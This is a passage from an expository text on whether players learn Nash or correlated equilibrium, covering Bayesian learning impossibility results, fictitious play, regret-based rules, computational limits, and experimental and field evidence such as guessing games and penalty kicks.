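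Nachbar proved this for many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, assuming the lists don't favour particular strategies in a way that already points to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, tossing a coin is a best response only for a player who is sure from the start that the other is tossing one too. He later extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003).

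In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replied that players need to be able to predict only the strategies on the list that rational players would use. In Rowena and Colin's game, Colin could ruin a Rowena who always plays C by always playing d. But this would leave him with nothing as well, so a rational Colin who had learned to predict her would not do it. Norman shows that this weaker requirement makes rational learning possible in many coordination games, where players want to match each other's choices. It doesn't help in matching pennies, where the strategy that ruins Ann is the best one for Bob.

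### Opponents with private tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found a conflict between rationality and prediction that doesn't depend on players' initial beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, Bob buys Ann an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, she buys him a cola or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

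Suppose first that Ann and Bob care only about today's result. If each makes a definite choice and each predicts the other's, one of them would rather have chosen differently. So if both predict well, at least one of them, say Bob, must be randomizing. He will randomize only if heads and tails are exactly equally good for him, given how likely he thinks Ann is to show heads.

After ten rounds, a player can have seen only finitely many histories, so he can have arrived at only finitely many probabilities. If his tastes can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the chance that one of those probabilities makes him exactly indifferent is zero. So at least one player predicts badly in every round.

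Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may randomize as part of a longer plan. Foster and Young proved that even with such players, if the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, at least one of them never learns to predict the other's behaviour and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. This holds however patient the players are and whatever they learn from each other's past moves. If both players knew that the stakes were a dollar each way, they could work out that the equilibrium is to toss a coin, and the problem would disappear.

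The proof requires players to respond to the slightest difference in payoffs. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* relaxes this requirement. Its players each hold a hypothesis about the others, choose a nearly best response, and replace the hypothesis when it fails a test against recent play. They are close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time. These players reason much as Arthur describes in his account of inductive reasoning, so in this case players with limited rationality come close to an equilibrium that perfectly rational players may not reach.

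### Beliefs large enough to include everyone

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) kept the assumption that players are rational and found a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies opponents will use. The set includes every strategy that a computer program can carry out.

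Programs face the same difficulty when they try to simulate each other and never finish. Wyeth and colleagues give all players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program also consults the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random. With suitable beliefs over this set, Bayesian players who know the game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game also converge to one if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a while.

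No computer can run the oracle exactly. A program can produce answers that get steadily closer to the oracle's, but it cannot calculate how close they are. The players must also share an oracle, which selects a single consistent solution to their beliefs about each other's beliefs. They therefore start with some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which presents an earlier version of the construction, describes itself as "purely theoretical".

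### Fictitious play

Players who follow simple rules avoid these paradoxes because their beliefs don't have to be right. The oldest such rule is fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950. A player following it best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions.

In matching pennies, both players' frequencies approach half heads and half tails, although neither player ever chooses at random. An observer who saw only the frequencies would think the players had learned the equilibrium.

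Sometimes players choose their actions with equilibrium frequencies but still do badly. Suppose two people repeatedly meet in a corridor, and each steps to the wall side or the window side. They pass if they choose different sides and bump into each other if they don't. Both start on the wall side, so each expects the other there again and moves to the window side. Now each has seen the other once on each side and is indifferent. If they choose the wall side whenever they are indifferent, the cycle repeats and they bump into each other every time. Each chooses each side about half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but in that equilibrium they would pass half the time on average.

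In the early 1960s, Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the frequencies never settle. Row and Column each name 1, 2 or 3. Row wins a point if the numbers match, and Column wins a point if its number is the next one after Row's, with 1 coming after 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player names each number a third of the time and has an average payoff of 1/3. The next table shows what happens under fictitious play if both players start with 1 and keep their current number when another is equally good.

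| Rounds | Row names | Column names | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | Column |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | Row |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | Column |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | Row |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | Column |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | Row |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | Column |

Whoever is losing eventually switches, and then the other player starts to lose. Each run between switches is about one and a half times as long as the one before, because there is more history to outweigh. By round 45, Row has named 3 in 69% of the rounds. By round 118 the figure has fallen to 26%, and it will rise again.

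Nachbar finds it disturbing that an outside observer would easily notice such a cycle, while the players never do. Each keeps assuming that the other chooses at random with fixed probabilities. But both earn more than they would in equilibrium. Over these 118 rounds, Row averages 0.39 and Column 0.61.

### Learning from regret

A player can also learn without forecasting anything, by considering how well other actions would have done in past rounds. Her *regret* for an action is how much higher her average payoff would have been if she had used it in every past round and the others had still done what they did. In the corridor, the two people never get past each other, but either would have done so about half the time by always choosing one side, so each person's regret for that side is about 0.5.

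*Conditional* regret is more demanding. It measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another only in the rounds where she used the first. Suppose Row and Column have played three rounds of Shapley's game.

| Round | Row names | Column names | Row gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Row has won 2 in total. Always naming 1 would have won her nothing, always naming 2 would have won 2, and always naming 3 would have won 1, so she has no regret about any single number. But if she had named 2 instead of 1 in the first round and kept her other choices, she would have won 3. Her conditional regret for replacing 1 with 2 is therefore 1/3 per round.

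The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell turned this into a simple rule in 2000. A player usually repeats her last action but may switch to another, with a probability proportional to her conditional regret for not having switched before. Row has just named 3 and doesn't regret it, so she names it again. If she had just named 1, she might have switched to 2.

They proved that if everyone follows this rule, conditional regrets disappear in the long run and the frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria. The second part follows almost directly from the definitions. If a referee picked a past round at random and told each player to repeat what they did in it, Row's conditional regret for replacing 1 with 2 would be the average amount she would gain by naming 2 whenever she was told to name 1. When no player has any conditional regret, nobody gains by disobeying,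 which is what correlated equilibrium requires. The frequencies therefore approach the same set under any other rule that makes conditional regrets disappear. Zambrano relied on a theorem of this kind in his defence of equilibrium at El Farol.

In Shapley's game, one such pattern gives equal weight to the six outcomes in which somebody wins. If Row is told to name 1, she knows that Column is equally likely to name 1 or 2, so she can't gain by switching. Each player averages 1/2, more than the 1/3 they get in the Nash equilibrium.

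For this to work, players only need to know their own payoffs and see what the others do. They don't have to know the others' payoffs or believe that anyone is rational. But the result only covers average play. According to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), players can have excellent long-run averages while their day-to-day behaviour cycles or is chaotic. If players have no regret about single actions but may have conditional regret, average play reaches only a looser condition called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by ignoring the referee and always using the same action.

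### Rules that ignore other people's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell also studied whether simple rules could reach Nash equilibrium. They called a rule "uncoupled" if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Most realistic learning is uncoupled, because people can usually see what others do but not what others want. In 2003 they proved that if players adjust smoothly and without randomness in response to current behaviour, no uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game.

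The game with Up and Down shows why other players' payoffs matter. Column's equilibrium strategy depends on Row's payoffs, which his rule does not use. If one of those payoffs changes, Column can tell only from how Row behaves.

Uncoupled rules can lead to approximate Nash equilibria when they use randomness and memory. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell found such rules, in which players keep doing what they are doing while it works well and otherwise try something at random. This is closer to blind search than to gradual learning. Hart and Yishay Mansour later showed that the time uncoupled rules need to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

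### Processes designed to converge

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They considered every process that moves players continuously from their current mixed strategies to new ones, without randomness or memory, even if it uses everybody's payoffs. They proved that for some games no such process converges to the Nash equilibria under a strict definition of convergence, which requires that tiny disturbances can never carry players away from the equilibria and back in a cycle.

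Their example is a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all mixed strategies has no hole in it. A process that converged in the strict sense would have to shrink this set smoothly onto the loop, which is impossible, just as nobody can press a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the result also holds for approximate equilibria with an error of up to about 0.09. It holds for slightly different games too, if the permitted error is somewhat smaller.

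Almost all games are nondegenerate, meaning that they have no coincidences such as a loop of equilibria. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a process that always converges, but it requires first finding an equilibrium and then moving every player straight towards it.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore moved the question from whether convergent processes exist to whether players could use them. They ask only that each step be efficient to compute, even if the process needs an enormous number of steps. They show that three families of processes probably fail this test in general:

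- In the first family, everyone moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium. The direction of a single step gives a line that contains the equilibrium, and a computer can efficiently find an equilibrium on a given line. If the steps were efficient to compute, finding an equilibrium would be too, and so would every other problem in PPAD.
- The second family divides the set of mixed strategies into regions and moves players towards an equilibrium in their own region. If the game has only one equilibrium, every step points straight at it, but if it has several, almost none do. One step from a random starting point would therefore almost certainly show whether there is more than one equilibrium, which is an NP-hard question. Computers could then solve all NP-complete problems efficiently with the help of random choices.
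- The third family contains any convergent process with an efficiently computable score that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If each step were also efficient to compute, every problem in PPAD would belong to a class called CLS, in which a score of this kind guides the search. Most researchers doubt this.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every convergent process. Under this conjecture, if one existed for all nondegenerate games and each of its steps could be computed efficiently, then P would equal PPAD, meaning that every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently. They have not proved this, and they show that a common method of proof, which uses a process's steps to find an equilibrium without looking at how the process works, is unlikely to succeed. Unless P equals PPAD, an adversary can answer every request for a step without revealing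 anything useful, and still produce a convergent process that fits all the answers.

### Where experience does lead to equilibrium

Experience supports correlated equilibrium as a description of average play in games in general, provided that players follow rules that remove conditional regret. It supports Nash equilibrium only in certain kinds of games.

One kind is two-player games with exactly opposed interests. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that frequencies under fictitious play approach equilibrium in these games, and low regret has the same effect. Suppose Moriarty and Holmes repeat their chase many times. Moriarty can guarantee an average of 40 by going to Dover with probability 0.6, so if he has no regret, he averages at least 40. Holmes can hold him to 40, so if Holmes has no regret either, the average is exactly 40. Each man's overall frequencies are then an equilibrium strategy.

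The players' behaviour may not settle down from one chase to the next, and under many standard rules it keeps circling the equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues list several newer methods, such as optimistic mirror descent, that make current strategies also converge. These methods work for games in which the players have opposed interests, but not for all games.

In potential games, actual play can settle too, because every change that benefits the person making it raises a single overall score. El Farol is an example if people allow for their own effect on attendance. If a pleasant evening is again worth 1, a crowded one −1 and staying at home 0, the score can be calculated by adding 1 for each of the first 59 people at the bar and subtracting 1 for each additional person.

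| People at the bar | Score | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Anyone at home |
| 59 | 59 | Nobody |
| 60 | 58 | Anyone at the bar |
| 70 | 48 | Anyone at the bar |

If people reconsider one at a time and switch whenever it benefits them, the score rises by 1 with each switch until exactly 59 people are going. They reach this Nash equilibrium without predicting anything. Which 59 people end up at the bar depends on who was going at the start and who reconsidered first.

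But if everyone reconsiders at once, the 70 people at a crowded bar all stay home the next week. The other 30 have no reason to go either, so the bar is empty. The week after, all 100 go. The two people in the corridor are also in a potential game, and they keep bumping into each other because both change sides at once.

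## What people do in experiments and in the field

Experiments can show how real people learn and what they do in a new game before they have had a chance to learn. They can also test whether people stop reasoning before they reach equilibrium because they can't go further or because they doubt that others will.

### First guesses

Nagel ran four sessions of her guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, three with a target of one half of the average, and three with a target of four thirds. Each session had 15 to 18 people, and the winner of each round got about $13. When the target is four thirds of the average, everyone writing 100 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone writing 0.

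| Target | Average first guess | Winning target | Level-1 guess | Level-2 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 of the average | 36.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 of the average | 60.1 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

With the two lower targets, nearly half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and only 6% were below 10. Few people went beyond level 2 in any version, and there was no need to, because the level-2 guess was already close to the winning target.

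In the sessions with the highest target, most people seem to have started their reasoning from about 50 and responded to that. Someone who reasons by ruling out numbers starts from 100, the highest number allowed. If people had started there and multiplied by four thirds, they would all have written 100, but no more than a tenth wrote 99 or 100.

### Newspaper contests

Students with five minutes to think might not reason as well as people with more time and more to win. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the laboratory results with three contests in which newspaper and magazine readers had one or two weeks to send in a guess. The target was two thirds of the average, and the prizes ranged from about $600 in cash to two transatlantic business-class tickets.

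| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

In all three contests, guesses clustered around 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. About 13% of readers chose the equilibrium, compared with none of Nagel's students in the two-thirds game. Time and training both seem to make people more likely to choose it. About 7% of economics students who had a week to decide chose the equilibrium, and the share was 20% to 40% in groups trained in game theory.

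Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 *Spektrum* readers whose comments on their guesses described the reasoning that leads to 0. Of these, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 had found the equilibrium but chose to guess higher, as a sensible player who doubts other people's reasoning would. Most of them still overestimated other readers' reasoning; 19 of the 29 guessed below 10, and the winning number was 14.7.

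Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers reported trying the game on friends, relatives or school classes before they entered. About half of them guessed between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader ran an online contest with 150 people, found that 14.81 would have won, and sent in 14.2.

The researchers had less control over these contests than they would have had in a laboratory. The *Financial Times* explained the rules with an example in which 20 won, which may have pulled guesses down. One *Expansión* reader emailed friends asking them to guess 100, so that a higher guess would win. The three contests still gave similar results, and the British and German distributions of guesses up to 50 were almost identical.

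### Guesses in later rounds

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The table gives the mean of the four session averages in the two-thirds game. The last column gives 4/9 of the previous round's average, which is the guess a player reaches by taking two steps of reasoning from that average.

| Round | Average guess | Winning target | Two steps from the last average |
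|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 24.5 | – |
| 2 | 23.9 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

The average guess in each round was close to the previous round's winning target. A player who copied the last winning number would therefore have guessed close to the average and lost, while one who took two steps from the last average would have done very well.

Guesses moved steadily towards the equilibrium, but not because people reasoned more deeply. In every round, the most common choice was still two steps of reasoning from the previous average. Nagel found that a simpler rule fitted better. Players tended to adjust their guess, as a percentage of the previous average, in the direction that would have done better in the last round. A player who chose 80% when 60% would have won, for example, would probably choose a lower percentage next time. Among players who had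 not just won, 73% of changes followed this rule.

Even after four rounds, hardly anyone in the sessions with lower targets had reached the equilibrium. Only one person in the two-thirds sessions wrote a number below 1 in the last round. In the four-thirds sessions, 68% wrote 100 in that round. Players in those sessions had a fixed number to learn, because 100 was the best choice from the second round on, while the best guess with the lower targets kept changing.

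### Changes that shouldn't matter

An equilibrium prediction can look accurate in one version of a game and fail in another version with the same equilibrium. Goeree and Holt tested ten such pairs on students who played each game once (*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, 2001).

In one game, two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Each receives the lower of the two claims, but the player who claimed more pays the other a penalty. A player who knew the other's claim would do best to claim one cent less, so the only rationalizable action is to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty.

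When the penalty was 180 cents, nearly 80% of the students claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When it was 5 cents, about 80% of the same students claimed the maximum of 300, and the average was 280. The penalty doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it affects the cost of being wrong. Someone who claims 300 against an opponent who claims 180 gets nothing with the 180-cent penalty and 175 cents with the 5-cent penalty.

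People don't necessarily move toward equilibrium with experience. Goeree and Holt also report a repeated version of the game in which claims could range from 80 to 200. With a penalty of 5, average claims rose with repetition from about 180 to 195, away from the equilibrium of 80. With a penalty of 80, they ended at 81.

Another set of games tests the odd feature of mixed equilibria described earlier, that a player's own payoffs don't affect how often she should choose each action. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The games differ only in Row's payoff from Top and Left.

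| Row's payoff from Top and Left | Row plays Top: equilibrium | Row plays Top: observed | Column plays Left: equilibrium | Column plays Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In the first version, equilibrium predicts behaviour almost perfectly. In the other two, it predicts Column's choices fairly well but Row's very badly. But the Row players' choices were not foolish. In the second version, Top earned an average of 84.8 cents against the Column players' actual choices, while Bottom earned 73.6.

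Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of both effects, because it assumes that players respond to their own payoffs and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. But Goeree and Holt chose their games to bring out such contrasts, so the results don't show how often equilibrium fails in general.

### How many steps people take

A single guess in the guessing game doesn't show how many steps of reasoning a player took, because her starting point is uncertain. In *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) avoided this ambiguity by testing whether people respond to changes in *other* players' payoffs.

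*Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016) illustrates the method with two games in which Ann and Bob each choose A, B or C. Whatever Ann does, Bob's best choice is A in the first game and C in the second. Ann's payoffs are the same in both games.

| Ann's choice | If Bob plays A | If Bob plays B | If Bob plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 16 |

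If Ann is sure that Bob is rational, she plays A in the first game and B in the second. If she ignores Bob's payoffs, the two games look the same to her, so she makes the same choice in both.

Kneeland extended this to four players in a ring. Player 1's payoff depends on what Player 2 does, Player 2's on what Player 3 does, and Player 3's on what Player 4 does. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Each person plays two versions of the game, which differ only in Player 4's payoffs. A rational person changes her action between the two games when she is Player 4. As Player 3, she changes it only if she also believes that Player 4 is rational, and each position further back requires another level of belief.

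Each of the 116 subjects played both games in all four positions, with at least 90 seconds for each choice and no feedback. The counts come from Kneeland's supplement and allow for some errors in the subjects' choices.

| Positions in which the subject responded to the change | What the subject believes | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None reliably | Not classed as rational | 7 |
| 4 | Rational, but no belief in others' rationality | 27 |
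| 4 and 3 | Also believes others are rational | 31 |
| 4, 3 and 2 | Also believes that others believe this | 25 |
| All four | At least one level more | 26 |

Nearly all subjects were rational in the simplest sense, but half stopped after one or two steps of reasoning. Common knowledge of rationality therefore describes few of them, even in a game with small payoff tables and plenty of time.

### Limited ability or doubts about others

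Kneeland's results fit both of Arthur's reasons for doubting deduction. People may stop reasoning because they can't follow the chain of deductions any further, or because they don't trust others to follow it.

The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta tried to separate these explanations in 2016. In their game, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and earn that many tokens. A player who names one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 tokens. Someone who expects 20 therefore names 19, someone who expects 19 names 18, and so on. People named lower numbers when the bonus was 80 tokens, and also when they faced opponents they thought were more sophisticated. So the number of steps someone takes is not set by a fixed limit.

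Friedenberg and colleagues point out that changing the opponent doesn't settle the question, because people may think harder when they face a clever opponent. They look instead for people who have thought about how others decide but don't count on them to decide rationally.

Suppose Ann thinks Bob is 80% likely to be rational. If he isn't, she expects him to choose the action that could earn him his lucky number, 6. That action is C in the first game and B in the second. Her best choices are then A in the first game and C in the second. Her action changes with Bob's payoffs, so she must have thought about how he uses them. But if she were sure he was rational, she would play B in the second game.

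When Friedenberg and colleagues applied this idea to Kneeland's data, they found that 47% of the people who had seemed to take only one or two steps had thought further about how others decide. For *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) then ran a new experiment with 295 students and could classify 267 of them. The first step in the table is the player's own decision.

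| Steps | Students, by how far they relied on rationality | Students, by how far they thought about others' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 39 |
| 2 | 84 | 57 |
| 3 | 7 | 38 |
| 4 or more | 44 | 133 |

In total, 159 students, or 60%, reasoned further than their trust in others' rationality can explain. This estimate is cautious because the method assumes the most trust in others' rationality, and the least reasoning beyond it, that the students' choices allow.

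Random mistakes might produce a similar pattern. To check, Friedenberg and Kneeland changed the game for about half of the students. Player 1 had the dominant action in this experiment, and they rearranged the payoffs of actions that Player 1 should never choose. This makes no difference to anyone who is sure that Player 1 is rational, and it gives nobody a reason to make more mistakes. But the share of classified students who relied on rationality for all four steps was 11% in one version and 22% in the other. People who doubt that Player 1 is rational do have a reason to respond to the change, because they must consider which foolish action Player 1 might choose.

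The choices of 88% of the students fitted a model in which they thought others were either rational or following a simple rule, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff. Among students who thought at least four steps ahead, those who doubted others' rationality could expect to earn £14.61 on average, while those who relied on it throughout could expect £13.31.

Other experiments show that ability also matters. Jin (2021), in *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, compared ring games in which everyone chooses at once with versions played in turns. People needed an extra step of reasoning to respond as well in the games played in turns as they had in the others. More than half of those who had taken two or three steps had reached the limit of their ability.

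The two-player guessing game is another simple test, because 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent writes. Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel reported in 2008 that only about a tenth of students, and little more than a third of professional economists and psychologists at conferences, wrote 0.

Experiments directly support Arthur's second reason, but it doesn't replace his first, limited ability. All these experiments used games that people could understand in a minute or less. In more complicated situations, limited ability probably matters more.

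### Market entry

Equilibrium does much better at predicting how many people enter a market. In a typical experiment, 20 people each decide whether to enter a market after learning how many firms it has room for. Suppose it has room for 11. Staying out earns 1. Entering also earns 1 if exactly 11 people enter, but each entrant earns 2 more for every empty place and 2 less for every entrant above 11. In equilibrium, either 10 or 11 people enter, or each person enters with probability 10/19, about 53%.

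The market entry game is much like El Farol, except that the experimenter announces a new capacity each round. In 1988 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that the number of entrants came close to equilibrium even though people could not communicate. "To a psychologist, it looks like magic," he wrote. James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale obtained similar results with groups of 20 in 1995. But they found that individuals didn't randomize in the equilibrium proportions. Some entered far more often than others, and people followed different rules.

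The total can match the equilibrium prediction even if some individuals make mistakes, because others have reason to offset them. Suppose a market has room for 60 of 100 people, and 20 of them always enter without thinking. If the other 80 know this, about 40 of them will enter, and the total will still be about 60.

In the guessing game, by contrast, sensible players add to the effect of others' mistakes. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the players are careless, the others do best to write about 14 instead of 0, which raises the average from 10 to about 21. Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr argued in 2006 that a few rational players can bring a group close to equilibrium when people do best by acting differently from others, but that a few irrational players can keep it far from equilibrium when people do best by acting alike.

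Learning can also produce the right total without much reasoning. Ido Erev and Rapoport showed in 1998 that simulated players could reach it by repeating whatever had paid well. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that people reason as equilibrium theory assumes.

### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks in football are a better test of whether individuals randomize correctly. The ball takes about a third of a second to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. The players' interests are exactly opposed, and both have years of practice.

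In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published a study of 1,417 penalties from professional matches. The table shows the percentage of penalties that kickers scored. The "strong side" is the side on which the kicker does better.

| | Goalkeeper goes to the weak side | Goalkeeper goes to the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at the weak side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kicker aims at the strong side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

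In equilibrium, goalkeepers should go to the weak side 42.0% of the time, and in the matches they did so 42.3% of the time. Kickers should aim there 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time. Most individual players also succeeded about equally often on either side and did not choose sides in a predictable order.

This accuracy is impressive because players have little to gain from it. A kicker who tossed a coin would still score at least 75.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% in equilibrium. But most players take or face too few penalties for anyone to detect small departures from equilibrium.

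In 2001, John Wooders and Mark Walker found that servers in major tennis matches won the point about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as equilibrium requires, but switched sides too often to be choosing at random.

Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij next asked whether footballers could use their skill at randomizing outside football. In 2008 they reported that professionals who played abstract card games in a laboratory, including one modelled on penalty kicks, came very close to equilibrium, while students did not. If this finding holds, people could learn to randomize in one setting and use that skill in another.

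Wooders reanalysed their data in 2010 and disagreed. Footballers who had used an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. This brought their overall frequencies close to equilibrium, but someone who randomized independently in each round would not compensate like this. The students were closer to equilibrium play than the professionals in this and other respects. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley also tested professional footballers, poker players and bridge players in the laboratory that year, and found that they did not play the equilibrium.

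The penalty data remain good evidence for equilibrium play in a familiar game with opposed interests, frequent practice and high stakes. There is much less evidence that players carry the skill over to other games.

### Which model predicts best

To compare theories fairly, researchers estimate each one on some of the data and test it on the rest. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown did this in 2010 with data from many published experiments on how people play a game the first time. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly. The best model combined a few steps of reasoning with mistakes that become rarer the more they lower the player's payoff, so each of the two main rivals to Nash equilibrium describes part of what people do.

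Machine learning can show how much these models leave out. In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang used it to predict the most common action in games where each player has three actions. They looked for games that their algorithm predicted correctly but the best existing model, level-1 play, did not. Level-1 players choose the action with the highest average payoff. But if one action pays 90, 45 or 0 and another always pays 44, many people prefer the second, although its average is slightly lower. Adding a dislike of risk to the level-1 model made it more accurate.

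Fudenberg and Liang then had an algorithm design new games in which this improved model would probably fail. The best predictor for these games was a hybrid that used each game's payoffs to choose between the level-1 model and a model that predicts the equilibrium best for both players.

Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2024) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games with two actions per player for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural models, so people's departures from those models were partly systematic. The researchers then built a simpler, interpretable model that was almost as accurate as the network. In this model, both the precision of people's responses and their ability to reason about others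 depend on how complex the game is.

This helps explain why a model that fits one group of games may fail in another. An economist who estimates precision or the number of steps of reasoning in simple games will expect too much of people in complicated ones. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect how many steps people seem to take, and they propose a new class of ring games to reduce the problem.

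The same limits appear when researchers compare the same people across different kinds of game. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber estimated people's levels of reasoning in guessing games and in games where players try to undercut each other. They reported in 2015 that a person's level in one kind of game did not predict their level in the other, or even whether it would be higher or lower than someone else's.

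People may also use a different method when a game has many moves, imagining only a limited amount of play before choosing a move. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) tests a model of a beginner who does this. In one experiment, people watched matches in unfamiliar games and predicted the next move. They and the model gave about the same probability to the moves the players made.
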